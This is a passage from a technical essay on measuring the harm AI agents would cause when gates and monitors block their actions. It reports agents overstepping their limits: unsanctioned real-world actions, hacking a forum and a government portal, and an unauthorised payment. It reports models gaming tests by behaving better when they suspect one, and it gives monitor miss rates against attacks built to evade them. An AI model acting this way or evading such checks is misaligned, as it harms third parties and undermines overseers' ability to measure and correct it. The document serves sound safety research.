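A simulation made only of text may also miss harm. Asif and colleagues compared a text-only version of their benchmark with one in which actions change a persistent environment. All 13 models did more harm in the persistent environment. The share of attacks that ended in an unsafe action rose from 1% to 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 44% to 58% for Mistral Large 3. When the benchmark tries alternative actions from a saved state, it records whether it executed each alternative in full, determined the result by a fixed rule or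 only estimated it. An operator who plays out blocked actions should also record this, since an estimated outcome is much weaker evidence.

### Exact replay with a placebo

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) is a benchmark built around exact replay. Its agents work in the simulated back office of an online retailer, where they issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock records. When an agent fails a task, another model reads the record and chooses one action to replace. The benchmark restores the state before that action by re-running everything up to it, and checks that every observation matches the original byte for byte. It then executes the replacement, and the original agent continues alone. A program compares the final state with the correct refunds, cancellations, stock changes and emails, so the score needs no judge.

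An agent might succeed on the second attempt by luck. Each test therefore includes a placebo, in which the program restores the same state, executes the agent's own original action and lets it continue. The score, based on five continuations of each kind, is

success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failures. The best, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 points and the worst 32.3, but no difference between models was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Every model failed to repair the same 5 failures. As a placebo, the program restored a failed run at a random step and repeated the agent's own action. The agent then succeeded 27.7% of the time, even though the researchers had kept only failures that agents rarely escaped when restarted from an early point.

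This suggests that each action a gate blocks should be played out more than once. If an action leads to harm in one continuation out of five, a single run will usually end without harm.

An operator can use the placebo to test the copy. The gate in the running example let through 100 actions that did harm, so restoring those sessions in the copy and repeating the same actions should usually produce the harm again. If the harm appears only 60 times, the copy is probably missing something important. A good result would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the 100 actions that got past the monitor may differ from the 900 it caught.

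In a second test, five models supervised runs step by step. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, the supervisor could allow the action or intervene by replacing it, but it could intervene only once per run. All five intervened in nearly every failing run, but this raised the success rate by only 31 to 46 points. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it diagnosed failures afterwards and 30.6 when it had to prevent the same failures. If other models show a similar gap, skill at explaining past failures is a poor basis for choosing a monitor. The supervised agents were small models making honest mistakes, so the results are weak evidence of how well a supervisor would handle an agent that is trying to deceive it.

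### Cars whose drivers took over

Self-driving car companies have used such simulations for years. During testing, a trained operator sits at the wheel and takes over if something looks dangerous. Taking over prevents crashes, but it also prevents the company from seeing whether the car would have crashed on its own.

In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall et al. (2020) reconstructed what would have happened without these takeovers. They gave the driving software the car's position and speed just before the takeover and the recorded sensor data, then simulated where it would have driven. They used the software version running at the time because later versions had learned from these events. If the simulated car overlapped with the recorded position of another road user, they also simulated that person's reaction.

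This last step prevents false crashes. Suppose the car starts slowing for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the operator takes over and maintains speed. The car behind has no reason to brake. Replaying its recorded path in a simulation where Waymo's car slows down would show a collision, although the driver behind would probably have braked. An agent's logs have the same problem, because they record what colleagues did after the gate blocked a deletion, not how those colleagues would have responded if their files had started to disappear.

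The data cover 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all from 2019. There were 47 contacts of any kind, 18 actual and 29 simulated, and 5 of the 8 most serious were simulated. Without simulation, the record would have included only 20 contacts, the 18 actual ones and two that Schwall and colleagues count as simulated because they would have been worse if the operator hadn't taken over. For more than 99.9% of takeovers, simulating what would have happened without the takeover produced no contact, but most takeovers had nothing to do with safety, so this doesn't mean the operators were overcautious.

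Even here, some results depend on assumptions about how people would react. In one simulated crash, Waymo's car has already stopped when a car coming the wrong way hits it at 29 miles per hour. Schwall and colleagues assumed that the other driver was drunk, exhausted or otherwise impaired, and so wouldn't have swerved.

Driving is still much easier to simulate than an agent's work. The simulation has to cover only a few seconds, in which other people can do little except brake or swerve, and records of real crashes and near-crashes show how quickly they react. The physics can also be tested. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes checking on a closed course that the real car brakes as hard as the simulated one. Even so, Waymo doesn't consider simulation alone enough to decide whether a car is ready. An agent may go on for hours after a blocked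 action and can use any command, and nobody has a comparable way to test a simulation of how strangers would react to a leaked password.

The use of real behaviour up to the moment of intervention does carry over. Schwall and colleagues consider this much more realistic than inventing the whole scenario. A blocked action has the same advantage, because the agent proposed it during real work.

### Sampling a one-in-a-million failure

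About 22.5% of the blocked actions in the running example would do harm, so simulating all 4,000 a few times would produce plenty of examples. Catastrophes may be far rarer. Suppose one session in a million ends in catastrophe. As with released actions, the relative error of the estimated rate depends on the expected number of harms, so an error of 10% requires about 100 simulated catastrophes, which would take about 100 million runs.

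Splitting can reduce this number enormously by dividing the path to the catastrophe into stages. Suppose the agent has to open a credentials file, then connect to an outside server, then upload the credentials, and each stage has a 1% chance of following from the one before. The operator simulates sessions until some of them open the file, saves their states and starts many new runs from there. The operator does the same for the runs that connect to the server. The estimated probability is the product of the three observed fractions:

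0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

With n runs per stage, each fraction has a squared relative error of about 99/n. These add up to 297/n, which must equal 0.01 for an overall error of 10%. That takes 29,700 runs per stage, or about 90,000 in total, roughly a thousandth of the number required for plain sampling.

This calculation assumes that every session that reaches a stage has the same chance of going further. Suppose instead that only one in 1,000 of the sessions that open a credentials file finds a master key, that a tenth of the sessions with the key end in catastrophe, and that sessions without the key never do. The overall probability is still one in a million. But the operator has only about 297 saved states after the first stage, and there is a 74% chance that none of them includes the master key. The estimate will then be zero, however many runs start from those states. If one of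 them includes the key, the estimate will be about 3.4 in a million. Reducing the error to 10% would take about ten million runs of the first stage alone.

The stages can also leave out a route to catastrophe. If half of all catastrophes come from agents that delete backups without ever opening a credentials file, the three-stage estimate will be half the true figure. Its standard error will not reflect the omission, because it measures only random variation between runs.

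Tests of language-model agents suggest that the ideal case is unrealistic. Asif and colleagues ran each combination of scenario and attack up to ten times. GPT-5.6 Sol took an unsafe action in 3% of the combinations when each was run once, and in 11% at least once over ten runs. If every combination had carried the same 3% risk on each run, about 26% would have produced an unsafe action within ten runs. The failures are therefore concentrated in certain situations, like the sessions with the master key. Asif and colleagues used repeated plain sampling rather than splitting, but an operator who used splitting would have to make sure that the saved states included enough of those situations.

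A gate can serve as a first stage, since it has already picked out 0.4% of the actions. Starting from blocked actions saves the operator from simulating the rest. However, a catastrophic action that the monitor doesn't recognise would never enter the sample.

### The cost of playing out every block

In September 2026, people concerned with AI safety circulated an argument that blocking hides how misaligned a model is, and that developers should therefore play severe blocked actions out in simulation. Invented tool responses may be good enough for measuring misalignment, because an agent's attempt to steal credentials is evidence about the agent whether or not the theft would have worked. Training a monitor to predict harm requires a simulation that matches the real environment more closely.

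Either would take a lot of computation. Five continuations of each of the 4,000 blocked actions make 20,000 runs. At 50 steps each, that is a million simulated steps, as many as the agents took in reality. The operator could play out only the 400 blocks that look most severe, which would take 100,000 steps. But whatever judges severity could easily overlook an action whose danger lies in later steps.

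Interpreting the runs can take more work than producing them. Canale and Soulis avoid this by having a program check every result, which works because each task has one correct end state. But there is no list of everything that could go wrong in a company for a program to check against. Two research teams, one at AISI and one at Anthropic, took nearly three months to investigate the single incident of July 2026.

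That incident also shows that a test environment can do real damage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the evaluators had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, which was standard in AISI's tests of this kind at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. If an operator plays out a blocked action in a copy that isn't fully isolated, the action can have real effects, and the blocked actions are the ones the gate rated most dangerous. The saved state may also contain working passwords. Replacing them with fakes is safer, but gives the agent another way to notice that something is wrong.

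### An agent that suspects a test

A simulated outcome can be misleading if the agent realises it is in a simulation. Any tool response in the simulation can reveal this, whereas when an operator releases an action in reality, the only possible clue that it is a test is that the action went through.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran 100 invented scenarios in which models worked on a hacking exercise and could attack people outside it. In 89% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and the other six models in less than 10%. When the researchers resumed the July incident, they excluded GPT-6 Astra's results because the model was too aware of the simulation for them to trust their conclusions.

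Such suspicions can bias the results in either direction. An agent that thinks its victims are imaginary may attack more readily than it would in reality, while one that thinks someone is testing its alignment may behave better. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of the simulated runs, and considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2%. Later Anthropic models tried it in 1% of runs or fewer but were much more likely to suspect a test, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement comes from better alignment. The real rate, 9 in 43, can't show how accurate the 60% is either, because the tasks differed and the real count includes other kinds of unsanctioned action.

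Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model can consider this without acting differently, but *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points to Anthropic's finding that in 43% of its audit transcripts, the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

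Experiments that change only the model's beliefs are more informative. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk on research into covert misbehaviour, reports that removing a model's awareness of a test increased harmful behaviour and adding it reduced it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's, Fable 5.1's, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The exact figures are tentative because the experiment took only a couple of days and tested only one added line.

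If suspicion reduced the harm from an agent's later steps in the same proportion, an operator who played out the 495 harmful credential searches from the running example would see harm in only about 100 of them.

Simulated harm is still worth taking seriously. Mythos 5 also described its real victims as simulated, so an agent's belief that it is in a simulation doesn't show that it would behave well outside one. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation. Good behaviour under the same suspicion should count for much less.

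Some simulations have also been convincing. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that models were close to chance at telling AISI's simulated coding sessions from records of real use. The models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, are now several generations old. A blocked action is a better starting point than an invented scenario because everything the agent remembers up to the block really happened. Only the continuation can reveal the simulation. The operator can limit the clues in it by running it on a full copy of the system instead of inventing the system's responses.

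### Training on simulated failures

When an operator plays out a blocked action, the monitor's input is the real session up to that action, and only the label comes from the simulation. This avoids a problem with wholly synthetic sessions. If all the harmful examples are synthetic and all the harmless ones come from real logs, a monitor can score perfectly in training by learning to recognise synthetic text, and then miss every real attack.

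Operators who do need synthetic sessions can reduce this risk with what Asif and colleagues call safe twins. In one pair, the agent is asked to share a confidential report with an outsider, while in the safe twin it is asked to share the report with an authorised colleague. The scenarios are otherwise as similar as possible, so a monitor can't tell them apart by their style. Asif and colleagues built the twins to test agents, but they would suit training equally well. The researchers also keep both halves of a pair in the same data split, so that nobody tests a model on the twin of an example it trained on.

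Some false zeros can remain in simulated labels if agents behave better because they suspect a test. Suppose playing out all 4,000 blocked actions reveals 700 of the 900 harmful ones and produces no false alarms. The training data then contain 200 false zeros, compared with 900 from the log alone, but those 200 may well be the cases in which the agent was most careful. An operator could rely on the simulation when it shows harm and ask a judge about the other blocked actions.

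The labels can also train models that find the causes of failures. Canale and Soulis describe an earlier system, AgenTracer, that inserts faults into agents' runs and replays them to produce such labels. It is harder to show that what a model learns from artificial failures works on real ones.

*Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) describes one reason why training in simulation might not carry over to the real world. In its example, a car learns to drive in a simulator without ambulances. On the road, it can't distinguish an ambulance from a large white car, so it keeps driving when it should pull over. More training in the same simulator won't help, because there are no ambulances to learn from. A monitor would have the same blind spot if every old folder in its simulated company were safe to delete, but a similar-looking folder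 in the real company held another team's only backup.

Their remedy is to have a person correct the agent or demonstrate the task, and then train a second model to predict where the agent is likely to be wrong, so that the agent can ask for help there. This worked better than simpler methods in two games, but it assumes that blind spots are correlated with something the agent can observe, such as a vehicle's size. The "real world" in these experiments was also a simulation, so the experiments didn't test whether the method would work on a road.

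A more direct check would be to train a monitor only on simulated harms and test it on real ones, such as the 100 harmful actions that the gate let through or Anthropic's 52 cases of overstepping. If the monitor caught most of them, its training would have transferred to failures of those kinds. The result would be much weaker evidence that it could catch catastrophes, since there may be none in either set.

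## Pooling incidents and near misses across systems

If agents cause a catastrophe once in ten million actions, a company whose agents have taken one million will probably have no example to train its monitor on. Twenty such companies would probably have at least one between them. Their safeguards also differ, so one company may have recorded the outcome of a type of action that another always blocks. Sharing records could therefore make up for both rarity and missing outcomes, as long as the companies' records don't all have the same gaps.

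### Borrowing outcomes from another company's gate

Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, show how systems that choose treatments, advertisements or videos can use outcomes logged elsewhere. They call each hospital, country or group of users a domain, and pool the logs of similar domains in a cluster. Inverse weighting normally requires that an action had some chance of being taken in the domain under study, but their method requires only that it had some chance of being taken somewhere in the cluster. The weight uses the action's average propensity across the cluster, adjusted for how common each kind of case is in each domain.

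Suppose companies A and B each see 1,000 credential searches with similar descriptions. A blocks all of them and B allows all of them, so the average propensity to allow a search is one half and each of B's outcomes counts twice. If 100 of B's searches cause harm, the estimated harm rate across both companies is 200 in 2,000, or 10%.

But B may allow these searches because they are less dangerous there, for example because its access keys expire after an hour. The true rate at A could be 25%. The problem resembles that of the reviewer who knew more than the log, except that the unrecorded knowledge is now in a company's policy. Natsubori and colleagues deal with such differences by splitting the expected outcome of action a in case x at domain k into two parts:

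expected outcome = g(x, a, cluster of k) + h(x, a, k)

All domains in the cluster share g, while h is specific to one domain. The weighted outcomes provide the shared part and a predictive model provides the rest. When only B has outcomes for an action, the method reduces to

estimate for A = observed rate at B + (predicted rate at A − predicted rate at B)

The model can be wrong about the harm rates at both companies as long as it gets the difference between them right. Suppose both companies allow file deletions, which do harm 2% of the time at A and 1% at B, and credential searches do harm 10% of the time at B. One model adds the same percentage point to the rate for credential searches and estimates 11% for A. Another assumes that every action is twice as dangerous at A and estimates 20%. A has no outcomes for credential searches, so nobody could tell from its log if both estimates were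 too low. Natsubori and colleagues say they don't expect the predicted differences to be exactly right in practice.

They tested the method on data from a video app, with 1,411 users, 30 videos and ten simulated domains. It stayed accurate when up to 80% of the videos had never appeared in the target domain, and when the old system made a fixed choice for about 70% of users. With one observation per video, the best competing method's mean squared error was almost seven times as large. Pooling all ten domains without allowing for their differences gave consistently biased estimates. These results are impressive for missing overlap, but the domains differed only in their mix of users and in how the old system chose videos. A given user liked a given video equally in every domain, so the experiments included nothing like B's expiring keys.

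The researchers chose the cluster by looking for domains with similar average rewards. For gates, this method would group companies with similar recorded harm rates, which could be a serious mistake because a company with a dangerous agent and a strict gate can have the same recorded rate as one with a safe agent and a lax gate. And if every company blocks the deletion of a hospital's only backup, no cluster will include data on what happens when the deletion goes through.

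### Partial pooling

A company may want to know how often catastrophes happen overall, without predicting the outcome of each action. Partial pooling estimates this rate by combining the company's own record with the rates at other systems, and gives the company's record more weight as it grows.

Suppose the rates at other systems follow a gamma distribution, a standard way to describe an uncertain rate, with a shape of 2 and an exposure of 4 million actions. This carries about as much information as two catastrophes in 4 million actions. The average is 0.5 per million, with a standard deviation of 0.35 to allow for real differences between systems. (Real catastrophes would have to be far rarer for anyone to keep running such systems.) A new system then takes 1 million actions without a catastrophe. To update the distribution, we add its catastrophes to the shape and its actions to the exposure:

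estimated rate = (2 + 0) / (4 + 1) = 0.4 per million

The table compares this with using only the new system's record, and with complete pooling, which assumes all systems have the same rate. The complete pooling calculation includes the other systems' 20 catastrophes in 40 million actions.

| Method | Estimate per million | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Own record only | 0 | 3 |
| Partial pooling | 0.4 | 0.95 |
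| Complete pooling | 0.49 | About 0.7 |

So partial pooling cuts the upper limit to less than a third of what the company could claim from its own record alone. The benefit shrinks as that record grows. After 10 million actions without a catastrophe, the limit would be slightly higher with partial pooling (0.34) than without it (0.30).

If every contributor has a gate, the pooled rate of 0.4 per million includes only the catastrophic actions that got past a gate, so it underestimates how often agents attempt them. If the gates stop 90% of catastrophic actions, agents attempt 4 per million, and if the gates stop 99%, they attempt 40 per million. Adding more gated systems would narrow the range around 0.4 but wouldn't show what share of these actions the gates stop.

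The gated rate is still useful to a company that plans to run a similar agent behind a similar gate, but it would badly mislead a company that wanted to remove its gate or whose gate was weaker than the others'. Contributors would have to share their blocked actions too for anyone to estimate how often agents attempt a catastrophe.

### Precursors in nuclear power

Nuclear regulators also have few disasters to learn from, so they study events that could have led to one. In 1978, a committee reviewing reactor safety in the United States recommended that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) analyse such "precursors". According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the NRC set up a programme for this in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. The programme mainly aimed to estimate the risk from all operating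 plants together.

In general, the estimate has the form

catastrophes per year = Σ (near misses of type j per year) × P(catastrophe | near miss of type j)

where a near miss is an event that would have led to harm had one more safeguard failed. The NRC also counts events that would have needed several further failures. The conditional probability comes from a risk model of the plant. As NRC (1999) explains, analysts map the failures that occurred onto accident sequences in the model, then calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too.

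For a simplified example, suppose a plant loses its outside power supply. It has two emergency generators, each with a 1 in 50 chance of failing, and if both fail, the crew has a 1 in 5 chance of not restoring power in time. The conditional probability of damage to the reactor core is

1/50 × 1/50 × 1/5 = 1 in 12,500

If one generator is already out for repair, the probability rises to 1 in 250. Analysts therefore check whether other equipment was also unavailable. In May 2024, an operator at the Watts Bar plant mistakenly closed a valve, disabling one of two cooling circuits while the other was out for maintenance. The operator reopened the valve four minutes later, and the NRC judged the risk very low.

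NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes two calculations. When an event that could lead to an accident occurs, such as a loss of power, analysts calculate the conditional probability of core damage. When equipment is faulty but no such event occurs, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. In general, an event counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

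American nuclear plants filed 165 legally required event reports in 2024, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Initial screening removed 141, and 9 of the remaining 24 turned out to be precursors. The NRC found one more precursor through an inspection, for a total of 10. There were 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the total estimated risk. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the conditional probabilities assigned to a few events.

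The earlier record is similarly uneven. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* counts 63,005 events that the NRC evaluated from 1969 to 2005. Only 262 had an estimated chance of core damage above one in a million, and three had a chance above one in ten.

### What a blocked action adds

A correctly blocked action is a near miss, so it is tempting to apply the same formula to a gate's log. Suppose the gate blocks 9 attempts at a catastrophe per million actions and there is no other safeguard. The conditional probability is then the chance that the gate misses such an attempt:

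| Gate's miss rate for catastrophic actions | Catastrophes per million actions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 |
| 10% | 1 |
| 50% | 9 |

The 9 blocks indicate roughly how often the agent attempts a catastrophe, if reviewers judged them correctly. But the answer is still uncertain by a factor of 100, because the miss rate is one of the numbers the operator was trying to estimate.

Testing is easier at a nuclear plant because staff can start an emergency generator without an emergency. One of the 2024 precursors was a generator that failed during a 24-hour test. An AI system's operator can test a gate on invented dangerous actions, but the gate may do better or worse on real ones. An agent trying to cause harm might also wait until a safeguard is down, whereas generator failures aren't deliberately timed.

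*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends measuring the rate of failures separately from the probability that a failure causes harm. This would require companies to log failures that they catch before execution and to let researchers use their private audit data. If a system has two safeguards, such as an approval gate followed by a network filter, these logs can also provide some evidence of how often the first one misses. If the filter stops 3 attempts for every 97 that the gate blocks, the operator learns that the gate misses about 3% of the attempts that at least one of the two can recognise. Attempts that both miss are not counted unless somebody notices the damage.

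### Near-miss reporting in aviation

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines.

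The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting scheme in 1975. The scheme had received no reports after six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The pilots' union said the regulator couldn't be the one to receive reports, and proposed NASA instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened under NASA in April 1976. It is voluntary and confidential, and has now received over 2.3 million reports.

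Reporters also get some protection from punishment. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains that the FAA will not fine a pilot or suspend their licence for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days and have had no violation in the previous five years. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA's analysts remove the reporter's identity, combine reports of the same event into one record and destroy the originals. If a report reveals a hazard, they can send an alert to whoever can fix it.

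NASA had issued over 8,150 such alerts by April 2026, but the reports aren't suitable for estimating a near-miss rate. The FAA warns that people report only some events, that whether they report can depend on how severe an event seems, and that most reports are unverified. It advises against using the data to estimate distributions or trends, but considers them very effective for finding hazards and precursors. Annual reports fell about 40%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, presumably because the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic, so the drop isn't good evidence that flying became safer.

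A similar system for AI agents could be valuable even if it never produced a reliable rate. If ten companies each contributed 52 real cases, as many as Anthropic has collected, they would have about 500 examples for training monitors, and each company could test its gate against tricks that had worked on others. Gates can also file reports automatically, so reporting wouldn't depend on people who might fear for their jobs. The companies that own the gates might still worry about lawsuits, bad publicity and their customers' private data, so they would need some of the protections that pilots get.

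### AI incident data in late 2026

The best-known public collections include the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that they contain only what someone has published or volunteered. This information is rarely enough for precursor analysis, which needs the whole chain of events and a list of the safeguards that worked.

Some laws now require developers to report incidents. The EU's AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Under a draft of the accompanying code of practice, providers would also have reported the chain of events that led to each incident, as far as they could reconstruct it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report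 it to the state. Both laws mainly cover serious harm and serious breaches of control, so an ordinary blocked action would rarely qualify, however dangerous it might have been.

International incident sharing has only begun. In November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines.

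OpenAI adopted its own voluntary disclosure framework under pressure. *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (MacDonald, 2026) describes how Reuters revealed an incident OpenAI had not disclosed, in which its agents hijacked a German wiki forum. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the EU code sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but that the wiki incident doesn't fit either category cleanly. OpenAI published the framework on 16 September, along with six reports.

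*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) puts the total at 19 incidents by 16 October. Most of the incidents happened in May or June, and OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later. In one, a model made an unauthorised payment on 26 June from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it, which OpenAI discovered in September.

Other people affected by an incident may learn of it even later than the developer. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that an agent accessed public and non-public files on an Australian government statistics site. This happened on 18 June, but OpenAI did not notify the responsible agency until 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients'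 records. Further delays followed within the government, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

The 12 weeks before the notification are longer than the 60 days Stripe allows for a disputed payment. Anyone who trained a monitor on a shared pool in August would have had no record of the breach and might have marked the session harmless.

### Who reports, and what

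*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between an incident and a public database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, make a record and report it. The report then has to reach the database and be judged within scope. Biases compound from one filter to the next. If a dramatic incident has a 90% chance of passing each filter, it has a 53% chance of appearing in the database. A less dramatic incident with a 50% chance at each filter has less than a 2% chance of appearing. The database would then overstate the ratio of dramatic to less dramatic incidents by a factor of about 34. A blocked action usually fails at the first filter, because there is no harm to detect.

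Even the developer's own checks can miss an incident. In another of OpenAI's cases, an agent bypassed the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The automated grader did not consistently flag this. Gradual harms are also easy to miss. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, explains that emotional dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event to report. An agent might similarly accumulate insecure settings over time, none of which looks like an incident by itself.

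Publicity affects comparisons between companies too. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) examined 1,901 incidents and found more linked to OpenAI than to any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. The databases overrepresent large English-speaking companies, so OpenAI's high count could reflect press attention or heavy use as much as the behaviour of its models.

*Quantifying Automation Risk* suggests a calculation called the E-value to judge whether a hidden factor could explain such a difference. If one group's rate is R times another's, the E-value is

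R + √( R(R − 1) )

When R is 2, this is about 3.4, so a hidden factor would have to be associated with both the group and the incidents by a factor of at least 3.4 to explain the entire difference. Selective reporting can explain it more easily. If journalists are only twice as likely to cover an incident at one company as at another, its recorded rate will be double the other's even when the true rates are equal.

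### Counts without denominators

Turning OpenAI's 19 cases into a rate requires knowing how many comparable actions its agents took and how many of those OpenAI checked. Nineteen cases would be alarming in a million actions and much less so in a trillion. Another company that has published two cases may have safer agents, fewer users or a worse monitor.

Better detection also raises the number of recorded cases. After these incidents, OpenAI extended its misalignment monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, so it may find more cases next year even if its models behave better. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which compares AI incidents with usage to help insurers, finds this problem in companies' disclosures. Its other sources have different biases. The AI Incident Database, for example, receives more reports when AI gets more public attention, but may receive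 fewer as failures become routine and journalists lose interest.

Some events appear more than once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* uses counts of notices to online platforms, which can include several complaints about the same incident. In the partial-pooling example, if the two catastrophes' worth of evidence came from one event that two companies reported, the estimate should be 0.2 per million instead of 0.4. Removing names to protect reporters makes such duplicates harder to find. OpenAI's hospital-bed case and the Medicare breach both took place in June on a government statistics site, and someone who knew only those details could easily count one event twice or merge two events into one.

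Counting an event twice can be correct if the count has a clear purpose. In 2023, the failure of one emergency generator at the Sequoyah plant raised the risk at both of its reactors, so the NRC recorded two precursors with different probabilities. A similar case for AI agents might be a stolen key that gives access to two companies' systems.

Companies also need to agree on what to count. If one reports every unauthorised action and another reports only actions that caused harm, the combined rate measures neither unauthorised actions nor harmful ones. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI acknowledged that the industry has no standard for reporting misalignment that appears in training, evaluation and deployment. A shared form could at least record harm, rule-breaking and lack of authorisation separately, along with the number of actions the monitor checked and whether a gate was active.

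### Systems that fail together

Many companies build agents on the same few models, so their failures are not independent. If ten companies' failure rates have a correlation of ρ with each other, they provide about as much evidence about the average as

10 / (1 + 9ρ)

independent companies. With a correlation of 0.5, ten companies count as fewer than two. The partial-pooling calculation doesn't allow for this, so it would give an upper limit that is too low. A million uneventful actions at each company say little about an instruction that none of them has yet received but that would make all their agents delete their backups.

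Shared causes of failure also affect the conditional probability in precursor analysis. Suppose a gate and a network filter each miss 1 dangerous action in 100. If their failures are independent, 1 in 10,000 gets past both. But if both rely on the same language model, and a tenth of the gate's misses come from a weakness that also defeats the filter, the rate rises to about 1 in 900. The NRC uses its precursor findings to improve how its plant models represent shared causes. An AI company would have to find the causes its safeguards share before it could model them, and its log may not contain an example if at least one safeguard always worked.

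Companies with different base models provide more independent evidence, but their outcomes are harder to transfer. Natsubori and colleagues face a similar trade-off when they choose the size of a cluster, since a small one limits bias and a large one provides more data. Similarity is an advantage, though, when the goal is to prevent a repeat. If an agent at one of ten companies using the same model gets around its gate, the other nine should treat this as an urgent warning, no matter how many actions their own agents have completed without harm.

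## Testing a monitor when real failures are scarce

Whatever data an operator uses to train its monitor, it still needs to know how many dangerous actions the monitor misses. For auto mode, published miss rates range from 5.7% to 81%:

| Dangerous actions in the test | Number | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real ones, from Claude's sessions inside Anthropic | 52 | 17% |
| Invented data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% |
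| Attacks designed to get past the classifier | Not stated | 12%, later 7% |
| Actions that followed deliberately ambiguous requests | About 142 | 81% |
| Clearly dangerous commands planted in permission requests | 1,053 | 11% |

Real cases are closest to what the operator wants to know about, but there are very few. The operator can produce invented cases by the thousand, so they give a precise estimate, but only for dangers that somebody thought of. Deliberately hard cases show where a gate fails but not how often it fails in ordinary use. Planted cases let the operator compare the gate with human reviewers on the same commands.

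### Why the figures can all be right

A gate's miss rate is an average over the kinds of dangerous action in the test:

miss rate = Σ (share of kind j) × (miss rate for kind j)

Suppose a gate misses 5% of blatantly dangerous actions and 70% of ambiguous ones. Its miss rate on a test set can then be anywhere from 5% to 70%, depending on the share of ambiguous cases. If 18% are ambiguous, it will miss about 17%. To estimate the gate's overall miss rate in use, an operator has to know what share of the dangerous actions in its own traffic are ambiguous.

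The 5.7% applies only to data leaks, not to deletions or changes to other people's computing jobs. Anthropic generated 1,000 attempts to leak data, for example by sending it to a website or putting a password in a web address, and disguised many of them. With so many cases, the 95% interval is narrow, at about 4.4% to 7.3%.

Miss rates also depend on how many false alarms the operator will accept. On its own, Auto mode's fast filter missed only 6.6% of the real cases and 1.8% of the invented ones, but it flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions. The slower second stage cut those false alarms to 0.4% but also cleared some dangerous actions that the filter had caught.

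Apollo Research tested harder cases by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It showed Anthropic some of the attacks that had worked, and Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then tested the classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. According to Anthropic, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The fall from 12% to 7% covers both sets of attacks. If the classifier also started at 12% on the unseen set, its new miss rate there was

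12% × 1/2 + 88% × 2% ≈ 8%

so most of the improvement carried over to new attacks. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for real traffic, because the attacks are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

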